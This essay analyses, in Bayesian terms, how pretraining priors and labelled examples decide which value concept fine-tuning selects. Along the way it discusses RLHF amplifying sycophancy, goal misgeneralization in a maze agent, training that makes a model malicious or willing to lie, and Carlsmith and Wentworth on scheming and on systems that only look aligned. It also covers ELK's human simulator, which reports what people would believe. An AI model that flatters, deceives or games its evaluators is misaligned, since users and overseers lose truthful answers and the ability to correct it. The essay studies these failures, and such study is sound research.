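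The result goes in the direction the formula predicts, but the networks needed more examples than an ideal learner would. Every label in these datasets was correct, and a learner that knew this would drop the one-word rule after the first separating sentence. The networks needed tens of these sentences, as if each were only weak evidence. One possible reason is that the data also fit a third kind of rule, which follows the single word except in sentences like the few separating ones.

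*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with GPT-2, trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever output earns a high score. The model had to continue film reviews positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively otherwise. In one task the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and a misleading feature, the word "review" before the rating, usually appeared with it. The harder the target feature was to detect in the model's internal activity, relative to the misleading one, the more separating examples training required. For the model to perform well on prompts with only the misleading feature, the share of separating examples had to be 1% in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in the hardest task.

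A difference in log prior odds would not easily explain a fifty-fold difference. A feature that is hard to detect probably also makes each example less informative, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the hardest task, the model often did badly on prompts with both features, perhaps because it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. If so, it had given up the competitor without adopting the target. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed to learn the basic task, so the exact shares mean little for current models.

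The third experiment casts more doubt on the formula. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earned almost as much reward as "go to the cheese". They varied the share of mazes where the two goals led to different places from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner until that share reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, but 1% was enough in a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

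By the formula, a smaller share of separating mazes should only mean longer training, because those mazes keep arriving. But in the dish task, much longer training helped only slightly. A theorem in the same paper may explain why. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If separating mazes make up at most a share ε of all mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most ε on average, so it is an acceptable result. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't establish which acceptable result training will reach.

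A Bayesian learner adds up all the evidence it sees, however rare, but approximate training can stop while the remaining mistakes are too rare to affect the average loss. The share of examples that separate the concepts then matters as well as their number. Eight separating examples among 8,300 may therefore be less effective at selecting a value concept than the same eight alone, although the formula treats the two sets as equal.

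### Errors that favour the competitor

In the worked case, annotators were equally likely to err on any pair. Suppose instead that flattery sways them, so that they mark the pleasing reply on 60% of separating pairs. If the learner still assumes random errors at a rate of 20%, each separating example now adds an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 bits of evidence for the target. A thousand examples, fifty of them separating, shift the odds by about 20 bits toward the competitor, which goes from being 1,000 times more probable than the target to being about a billion times more probable.

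Once annotators favour the competitor on more than half of the separating pairs, extra data makes the learner more likely to select the competitor. An audit of overall label quality would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because the total error rate rises only from 20% to 22%. The trainer would have to check the separating pairs on their own, which requires knowing what the competitor is.

Real preference data shows evidence of this kind of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that annotators were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. Developers often use such data for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the replies annotators prefer, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

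Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how a bias in the labels passes through these two stages. Sycophancy in their sense means agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters favour agreement strongly enough, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. For the second stage, they use a standard idealisation in which the probability of a reply y after training is

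new probability of y ∝ base probability of y × e^(β × score of y)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the score in place of the likelihood. It applies to replies to one prompt and not to whole concepts, but the effect of a biased score is the same.

Suppose a base model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time, and every reply that agrees scores one point more than every reply that corrects it. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by e^β. At β = 1 the model agrees 40% of the time, and at β = 3 it agrees 83% of the time. If the base model almost never agreed, agreement would still be rare after moderate training.

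Real scores vary within each group of replies, so the averages can be misleading. As β grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if flattering replies score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

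They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This remedy works only for a competing concept that someone has already identified, because the penalty requires measuring how much each reply agrees with the user.

### How much one label can tell

Separating labels can average 1.2 bits each, even though the one-bit limit on yes-or-no answers still holds. That limit applies to the average information expected under the learner's own probabilities before it receives the label. The 1.2 bits is an average over the labels that actually arrive when the target is right. A learner that starts out nearly certain of the competitor assigns low probability to most of those labels, and less probable labels carry more information.

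Suppose a learner considers 1,024 concepts equally probable, and a particular case is a positive example under exactly one of them. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1/1024. A yes leaves a single concept and removes ten bits of uncertainty. A no rules out only that concept and removes about 0.0014 bits. On average, the learner can expect 0.011 bits from the question, compared with one bit from a question that splits the concepts evenly.

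A single yes-or-no label can replace ten, but a learner can't count on it. A trainer who already knows the target has a better chance, because they can look for a case that every serious competitor gets wrong. Whether such a case exists depends on the competitors. If, for each possible case, half of them give the right answer, no label can provide more than one bit of information, however well the trainer chooses.

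Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, go further. They argue that a label that costs few bits to transmit can still remove many bits of uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and they use this to explain how a little fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has. Their proposition starts from m equally probable hypotheses and k possible labels, and it has two conditions:

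- exactly one hypothesis predicts the observed label, and
- each possible label has exactly m/k hypotheses predicting it.

Under the first condition, one hypothesis predicts the observed label, and under the second, m/k hypotheses do. Both can hold only if m = k, which with yes-or-no labels means two hypotheses and one bit. The paper illustrates the proposition with eight hypotheses, which one example reduces to one, for a gain of three bits. The learner must then have given the observed label a probability of 1/8, so the label also takes three bits to transmit. For equally probable hypotheses that predict without error, the number of bits gained always equals the number needed to transmit the label, because both are the logarithm of m divided by the number of hypotheses that survive. An appendix to the paper notes that they are equal when m = k, but the two conditions allow no other case.

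The mutual information between label and hypothesis, the average amount one reveals about the other, never exceeds the entropy of either. Donoway and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that it can be as large as log m even if the label's entropy is small.

A weaker form of their practical point still holds. If pretraining has left only a few serious candidates, a few labels are enough because there is little uncertainty to remove. Longer answers can also give a learner more information than a preference label does. A person writing an example reply chooses among far more than two possibilities, so the one-bit limit no longer applies. But much of what is unpredictable in a written reply is its wording, which provides little information about the writer's values.

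### Choosing which cases to label

In the worked case, a trainer who labels only separating pairs needs nine examples instead of 166 for even odds. To do this by hand, the trainer must know where the concepts disagree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the competing concept. A second program selects the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best achievable score, a shortfall known as *regret*. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in exactly the mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so the program presents more of them.

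In the corner task, every version tested worked when 1% of the underlying mazes separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which also changed the mazes it had found and was given the best achievable score, was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested. But when it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests.

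The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the separating cases. A reliable reward is easy to provide in mazes, since the cheese is either eaten or not. For human values, people often judge the separating cases badly, as with the flattering replies, so a method that seeks out these cases would collect more misleading labels.

The learner can also choose the questions, as in Chan and Cotterell's method for identifying computer programs. They bound the number of questions by adding up the surprise of each answer. The answers in their setting contain no errors, so the target fits all of them. When the learner receives an answer to which it gave probability q, it rules out every program that predicted a different answer. This multiplies the target's probability by 1/q, so the target's log probability rises by log(1/q), which is the surprise of that answer.

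Suppose the most probable answer to each question has probability at most 2^(−γ), so that every answer is guaranteed to carry at least γ bits. The learner stops when one concept has more than half of the total probability. A target with prior mass p, where p is at most 1/2, reaches that point after no more than

⌊(1/γ) × log2(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

answers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 1/1024 this is 10 answers at one bit each, or 23 at 0.4 bits each. The bound holds for any way of choosing the questions, and a better way simply raises γ.

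But the bound limits only when the learner stops. The learner returns a wrong concept exactly when some concept with a higher prior probability than the target fits every answer. This is because error-free answers rule out concepts without changing the relative odds of those that remain.

This condition is strict. In the worked case, if the two concepts are the only candidates, the competitor starts with 99.9% of the probability. That is already past the learner's stopping point, so the learner returns the competitor without asking any questions. Yet with error-free answers, one separating question would have eliminated the competitor. A learner's confidence is therefore a poor guide to when to stop, because a bad prior makes it confident too early.

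Something similar happened in their experiment on 1,114 Python functions. The table gives the share of functions each model identified, starting from one input-output example. In the first column, the language model acted as an agent, choosing its own questions and deciding when to stop. In the second, the method returned the most probable program without asking any questions. The last two columns give the average number of bits an answer was guaranteed to carry.

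| Model | Agent | No questions | Random questions | Most informative questions | Bits, random | Bits, most informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.2% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 16.8% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 33.5% | 0.34 | 0.72 |
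| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3% | 15.9% | 24.3% | 24.1% | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 13.6% | 15.6% | 17.1% | 0.39 | 0.79 |

The method beat the agent for every model except Ministral 8B. The largest gain was 22 percentage points, for Olmo 3 7B starting from ten examples, and the method used up to 10.5 fewer examples than the agent. The choice of questions had little to do with this advantage. The most informative questions guaranteed about twice as many bits as random ones but reduced the number of examples by only about one per run. The four ways of choosing questions that Chan and Cotterell compared differed in accuracy by at most about six points for any model.

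The questions made little difference because most failures had other causes. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, none of the programs the model proposed fitted the answers, so there was nothing for the questions to select. In most other failures, a wrong program reached more than half of the probability while still fitting all the answers. Of the runs with a reported bound, 77% stopped after a single answer, as one would expect from priors this overconfident.

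Some of this is fixable. Accuracy was still rising when the method considered 256 candidate programs at a time, four times as many as in the main experiment, and a different prompt or more varied sampling made early mistakes less common. The test itself may also explain some of the measured overconfidence. The functions came from programming benchmarks, with their names removed, and Chan and Cotterell point out that the priors might be better calibrated for programs people would consider plausible. For a value concept, the equivalent would be a model whose prior fits what people usually mean by a good reply but does badly on a developer's particular standard.

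## Pretraining as the source of the prior

A model can learn concepts and their probabilities in pretraining even though nobody gives it a list of them, because predicting a document well often requires guessing what kind of document it is.

Suppose 20% of the book-review columns in a training text come from candid critics, who pan 80% of the novels they review. The rest come from kindly critics, who pan 20%. No column mentions which kind of critic wrote it. The best forecast gives a column's first review a 32% chance of being negative (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). If the first review is negative, the odds that the critic is candid rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the best forecast for the second review is 50%. After two negative reviews, the forecast for the third is 68%.

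Suppose the concept "candid" produced 20% of the training documents. A Bayesian learner that gave "candid" a prior of 20% would then make the best forecasts on average, so training that only reduces prediction error pushes a network towards the same forecasts. In this idealised case, a concept's prior mass is the share of documents it produced.

### Hidden concepts and prompts

*In-context learning* is a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained it along these lines. In their theory, each document has a hidden concept that determines which words tend to follow which. The concept behind short biographies, for instance, leads from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi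 as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The two examples act as evidence for the biography concept, and the prediction is an average over concepts:

probability of an answer = sum over concepts of (probability of the answer under the concept × posterior probability of the concept)

However, prompts don't look like the training text. No ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps can distort the comparison between concepts. The main theorem therefore requires the right concept to be *distinguishable*, meaning that for every competing concept, the evidence in an average example (a KL divergence summed over its words) must exceed the error the jumps can introduce. The odds of each competitor then shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and with unlimited examples the predictions become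 as accurate as possible. The right concept's prior mass doesn't affect this limit, provided it isn't zero.

Closely related value concepts may not meet this condition. When one concept favoured accurate replies and the other favoured welcome ones, the average example provided only 0.06 bits of evidence for telling them apart. If the jumps can introduce more error than that, the theorem no longer guarantees that the learner will select the target. Xie and colleagues prove a weaker result for such cases. A competitor this hard to distinguish predicts nearly the same words as the target, so confusing them adds only a small error, which shrinks as the examples get longer. As with the Occam bound, the learner can be right almost everywhere without having selected the target.

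They also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept, or when the prompts used concepts outside the original five. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, although order would not affect an ideal learner that treated the examples as independent. The theorem assumes that the model fits the pretraining text perfectly, but these networks fit it only approximately.

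Wies, Levine and Shashua, in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to a finite number of examples and to imperfect pretraining. They assume that every concept has some minimum prior probability. The number of examples needed then grows at most polynomially with the logarithm of one over that minimum, and with one over the KL divergence between the target and its nearest competitor.

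The proof by Wies and colleagues works even if someone flips the example labels at random, because a model can infer the task from the inputs alone. For example, a list of film reviews suggests that the task is to judge films. They note an exception for tasks that differ mainly in their labels, which usually includes value concepts. "Accurate" and "welcome" can be used to judge the same pairs of replies, so only the labels can show which concept is meant.

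### Concepts that are rare in the training text

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derived a bound that contains the target's own prior mass. Let π be the target's prior probability, or its probability density if concepts vary continuously, and let T be the number of examples. The average divergence between the target and the concepts that remain plausible is at most

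((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) × ln(1/π)/T + smaller terms

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how the divergence is measured. At ρ = 1/2 the first factor is 3. As in the Occam bound, a logarithm of the prior is divided by the number of examples.

The bound depends strongly on how much probability the pretraining distribution gives to rare tasks. Suppose each task is a number, most training tasks lie near 0, and the target is 10. If the density of tasks falls off like e^(−θ²), as in a bell curve, ln(1/π) is about 100 nats. If it falls off like 1/θ⁴, ln(1/π) is only about 9 nats (leaving out constants in both cases). Selecting this target therefore takes about one-eleventh as much evidence under the second distribution, which has a heavier tail.

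With heavier tails, a network also needs to see more distinct tasks in pretraining before it generalises well. Azizian and Hasan trained networks to fit straight-line relationships from examples in the prompt. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, heavy-tailed training did better than light-tailed training on tasks far from the usual ones, but worse on tasks close to them. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed advantage disappeared.

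For language models, this suggests that a moral outlook found occasionally in the training text could be far easier to select than one that almost never appears there. But the experiments covered only numerical tasks, and the bound assumes a model that predicts as well as an ideal Bayesian.

### Testing whether in-context learning is Bayesian

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this assumption. If a coin of unknown bias has come up heads 15 times in 50, a Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely gives the next flip a 16/52, or 30.8%, chance of heads. If the Bayesian then imagines that flip, a head raises the forecast for the following flip to 17/53 and a tail lowers it to 16/53, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 30.8%. This is the *martingale property*. If a model lacks it,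 its forecasts drift as it generates more data of its own.

Falck and colleagues gave six language models 50 simulated coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from that range were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also fell more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would as examples accumulated.

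The paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but its test can rule out only Bayesian learners for which the order of the data is irrelevant. Order matters in most text, including the documents of Xie and colleagues, where each word depends on what came before. A learner could apply Bayes' rule perfectly to concepts that generate such text and still fail the test.

The failures matter for counting examples because simply summing the evidence assumes that labels are independent, and these models did not consistently treat even coin flips as independent. But the models are all from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

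### Why better pretrained models need fewer examples

Results about prompts don't cover fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, explain why fine-tuning might need fewer examples when the pretrained model is better. They argue from how much is left to learn and don't mention a prior.

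They divide a pretrained network into two fixed parts and train a small *adapter* between them. The first part turns the input into features, the adapter transforms the features, and the second part turns the result into an answer. The key assumption is that some adapter of a given kind brings the whole network close to the target. With n examples, the average error is then at most a constant times

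approximation error + ln(number of distinguishable adapters)/n

The second term has the same form as the Occam bound. If all K adapters are equally probable, each has prior mass p = 1/K, so ln K = ln(1/p).

Many earlier results bounded the error by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with pretraining data and one that shrinks with target examples. In these bounds, more pretraining could not speed up learning from the target examples. In Fukuchi and colleagues' theorem, it can if it allows a simpler adapter to suffice. They assign each class of adapters a number β, which is higher for simpler classes. When the second part of the network is smooth enough, the error falls roughly as n^(−2β/(2β+1)), where n is the number of target examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 examples at β = 1/2 but only 1,000 at β = 1.

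The theorem assumes that more pretraining simplifies the adapter, and the paper doesn't explain how to train a model with this property. The paper's experiments fit this assumption. An image network with 68 million parameters did best on clip art with a single-layer adapter, while one with 26 million needed a more complex adapter. The theorem does not directly cover LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that makes small changes to many layers.

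A simple adapter might also exist for a competing concept. If a model represents both what is accurate and what the user would like to hear, a small adjustment could be enough to learn either one. Better pretraining would then make both easier to learn, and the choice between them would still depend on their prior odds and the examples that distinguish them.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

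*The persona selection model* (Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah) treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant, which would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes express a desire to harm people. Someone who adds security flaws that nobody asked for is probably not a competent and ethical assistant. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same code is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the trained model does not become broadly malicious.

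Suppose a helpful character adds an unrequested flaw in 1% of coding tasks and a malicious one does so in 50%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which is 5.6 bits of evidence, so two of them outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against malice. If the user asks for the flaw and both characters comply 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change and the same code is no longer a separating example.

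Other characters might write flawed code too. If a careless programmer also leaves flaws in 50% of tasks, these examples can't distinguish carelessness from malice, and whichever was more probable in the base model remains more probable.

The choice between two acceptable-looking replies can also be evidence. Suppose a developer wants the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The Assistant could say that it doesn't know the instructions, or that it can't disclose them. Both replies protect the instructions, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first reply would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

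A model can learn about a character from descriptions of its behaviour as well as from examples. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of this.

### Where fine-tuning differs from conditioning

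In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning is *conditioning*. The fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor of text, and the examples only change the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong.

In one experiment, a user's message promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant gets a dice problem, and if it lands tails, the Assistant has to help poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off as the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Learning about the Assistant's character should not change a pure predictor's forecast of how a user's coin lands. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text the model produces outside the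 Assistant's own turns. Such influence is compatible with a looser persona account but not with strict conditioning.

Post-training, the stage after pretraining, also creates some internal features that the base model lacked. In one cited study, these made up less than 1% of the total, but such features often concern behaviour where value concepts matter most, like refusing requests or responding to false information.

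A distribution over characters can also leave out relevant possibilities. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead users even though neither character lies. A prior over single characters only gives this switching no probability.

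Even if the base model contains every relevant concept, gradient descent may select among them differently than Bayesian updating would. It moves in small steps from the current weights, so it may favour concepts that are easy to reach or that reuse existing machinery. Marks and colleagues expect a bias towards reuse, and compare it to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. The bias acts like a prior, but it need not match how common a concept is in the training text. For example, a concept behind 1% of documents might require a smaller change to the weights than one behind 10%.

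### Comparing trained networks with Bayesian samples

For small networks trained from scratch, gradient descent comes surprisingly close to Bayes' rule. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network per experiment, each from different random weights, until it classified every training example correctly. They then counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set occurred.

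The Bayesian probability of a pattern is its frequency among randomly drawn networks that fit the training set. Mingard and colleagues estimated this with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The estimates ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly produced the few patterns with the highest estimates. Even among those, each pattern's estimated probability was close to how often training produced it. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had a measurable but much smaller effect.

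The agreement is not exact, and there is reason to expect differences. The Bayesian figure is the share of random weights that already produce a given pattern, while the training figure is the share of random starting points from which training reaches it. Training can reach a solution from many starting points even when few random weights produce it.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that training real networks probably does not sample from a Bayesian posterior. A noisy variant of gradient descent would do so in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. They endorse a weaker hypothesis, that the chance of ending up in a region of good solutions is proportional to its share of the initial distribution. Within a region, the optimiser can favour some solutions over others. They also suggest that adaptive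 optimisers such as Adam partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions, which would make the effective prior depend on the optimiser.

Neither work examined fine-tuning, which starts from one particular set of pretrained weights. That starting point greatly changes the prior. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, is about one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Their method is more likely to overstate the number of bits than to understate it. A developer who starts from the trained weights needs none of those bits. Close agreement for networks trained from scratch is therefore only indirect evidence for the Bayesian picture of fine-tuning.

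### Long reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues are less sure that their account will hold if developers greatly extend post-training, especially reinforcement learning. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman levels at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so their goal-directed behaviour can't have come from characters in a training text. Enough reinforcement learning might likewise produce goal-directed behaviour in a language model that no persona accounts for.

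The evidence on how much post-training adds to a model's abilities is mixed. *The persona selection model* cites one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes uncommon in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. It also cites work by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

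The kind of task may matter as well as the amount of training. A character from the pretraining text can plausibly answer questions or write code. It is much less clear which character would read industrial sensors or directly run hundreds of factories, so training on such work may have less to reuse. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They think it could plausibly remain as useful or become much less so.

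The risk is that training selects a competitor that had almost no probability in the base model. A low prior gives only limited protection, because the competitor's disadvantage in bits is the logarithm of the odds against it. A competitor that starts a billion times less probable than the target is about 30 bits behind, and a long course of training in which rewards consistently favour it could supply far more than that.

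### What the prior is relative to

The share of documents that express a concept is too crude a measure of its prior mass, because it ignores how fine-tuning finds solutions. The base model's probabilities are closer to what a trainer needs, but they depend on the format of the text. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, the model treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file. The same request in a chat would have produced a poem, but without the chat format the Assistant's character had little chance to affect the output.

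A more useful definition fixes the pretrained model, the training method and the format of the data. A concept's prior mass is then whatever probability makes Bayes' rule correctly predict how the model's behaviour changes as examples accumulate. Changing the optimiser, or replacing sample dialogues with documents that describe the Assistant, may therefore change the prior. The format has to include the prompt because, as the insecure-code case shows, what the code is evidence for depends on whether the user requested the flaw.

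The definition doesn't guarantee that such a probability exists, but experiments can test whether it does. If it does, an estimate based on the effect of ten examples should predict the effect of a hundred, and it should still work when the share of separating examples changes. Such predictions may fail, as they would have for the simulated mouse. When separating mazes were rare, training it for longer helped so little that no single prior probability would have predicted the result.

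## Whether pretraining favours the intended value concept

Nobody has measured the prior mass of the intended value concept in a large language model, so the debate about it rests mainly on argument. Optimists expect pretraining to produce a good concept of human values, because such a concept helps the model predict text. They also expect fine-tuning to reuse that concept, and most of the objections concern this second claim.

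### The case for a high prior

A network that predicts human text often has to predict moral judgements. If a man tells an advice columnist that he read his sister's diary, the likely reply depends on what the columnist thinks of that. The network also has to predict the punishment from the facts in a court report, and a friend's anger from a betrayal in a novel. A single concept of wrongdoing improves all of these predictions, and it probably takes up less of the network than a separate rule for each kind of document.

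*Alignment By Default* gives a more general reason. Wentworth calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it summarises whatever about an object matters to things far away from it. "Tree" leaves out the position of every cell, because noise wipes out the influence of such details at a distance. A network with limited capacity should therefore learn "tree", although a simulation of every molecule wouldn't need it. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction ends up with a simple embedding of human values. GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions have since made this part of the case look stronger, though they don't show how compactly the network stores the concept behind them.

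The order in which a model learns things may also matter. In an essay on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith argues that natural selection could never have aimed human motives directly at spreading genes, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. Pretraining, by contrast, requires a model to learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so the model already has them when a trainer starts to reward honest answers. Carlsmith concludes only that this makes such concepts more likely to shape the model's motives. He accepts that a model can have a concept of honesty without being motivated by it, and he thinks the motives of AIs built with current methods may well be strange.

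Reusing a concept also seems to take little extra information. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a model with a trillion parameters that devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty and has at least 10,000 such concepts, so each takes at most about a million parameters. Once the model has the concept, turning it into a goal may require only a pointer, such as "go for that". If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. By the Occam bound, about 3,770 random examples are enough to get the error below 1% with 95% confidence for a target with prior mass 2^-50, though 50 examples would be enough if each label supplied a full bit.

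Carlsmith calls the 50 bits an intuition pump, and a real network might need ten bits to point to one concept and several hundred for another. Short pointers, like simple adapters, also help competing concepts. If the pointer to "what the user would like to hear" is as short as the pointer to the intended concept, the prior odds between the two are even.

### Who pays for the pointer

Participants in a forum discussion disagreed about whether pretraining reduces the number of bits the trainer must supply or only changes when they are supplied. One suggested that human values could be very complex and yet almost entirely deducible from the pretraining text, in which case later training would only have to supply a pointer to them. Another replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and that picking one of M possibilities takes at least log2 M bits, whether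 they come from pretraining or later training. The response was that 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) amount to about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, so some bits are far easier to supply than others.

The two positions are compatible. If the target has probability 2^-1000 before pretraining and 2^-50 after it, selecting it still takes 1,000 bits in total, but the text has supplied 950 of them and the labels must supply only the other 50. This helps the trainer a great deal, because the text already exists, whereas someone has to produce and check the labels.

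Pretraining text can favour the intended value concept only if it bears on how something like the Assistant behaves. Two hypotheses that predict the text equally well keep whatever odds they started with. A model could therefore learn exactly what honesty is from millions of documents without an honest Assistant becoming more probable than a flattering one. For this reason, we can infer little about the 50 bits in dispute from the figure of 10^15 bits.

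### Approval as a rival to goodness

Wentworth estimated that alignment by default had roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in the near future and perhaps 5% over the long run. Most of his doubt was about fine-tuning, which he thought had only a 10–20% chance of selecting the simple embedding even if it existed.

His reason is that any process for collecting data about what people want is at best a proxy for what they want. The concept "whatever the annotators will mark as better" predicts the labels as well as goodness does when the annotators are right, and better when they are wrong.

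Wentworth hoped that the labels might be good enough for human values to be useful for predicting them, but too poor for the system to work out in detail how people produced them. The system would then use its model of human values as a stand-in for the trainer's proxy. He warned that this range of label quality may not exist, and he expected most training objectives in practice to miss it. Developers could try several objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but that might select systems for looking aligned. He considered this kind of deception the most likely way for the plan to fail.

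The odds calculation shows how wide the window could be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crude rule such as "prefer the longer reply" starts out 1,000 times more probable than goodness, and approval starts out 1,000 times less probable than goodness. Annotators make random mistakes on 20% of pairs. Goodness and the crude rule disagree on 5% of pairs. Another 1% of pairs contain a misleading reply that fools the annotators, who mark it as better 80% of the time.

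On average, goodness overtakes the crude rule after about 166 labels, and approval overtakes goodness after about 830. Goodness peaks at around 300 labels, with about 98% of the probability. If misleading replies fool annotators on 5% of pairs instead of 1%, goodness never leads. The crude rule leads until about label 166, and approval leads after that. More random error doesn't help goodness, because it slows the decline of the crude rule as much as the rise of approval.

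A trainer could leave out every case that might fool the annotators. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analysed this strategy for an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show, and developers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. They use only cases that people can judge with confidence. Two quite different reporters would do well:

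- The *direct translator* puts into words what the AI has worked out about the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

If a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. They give identical answers on the training cases, so only the prior can favour one over the other. A single mistaken label in the training data would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

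The prior may also favour the simulator. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that an AI that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but might need new machinery to express its own knowledge in words. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the worst case, in which the AI's concepts are so unlike a person's that translating between them takes a very long description, while the person's model of the world is comparatively simple. The AI need not want to please anyone for the simulator to be favoured. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the simulator may just be a much simpler way of producing answers.

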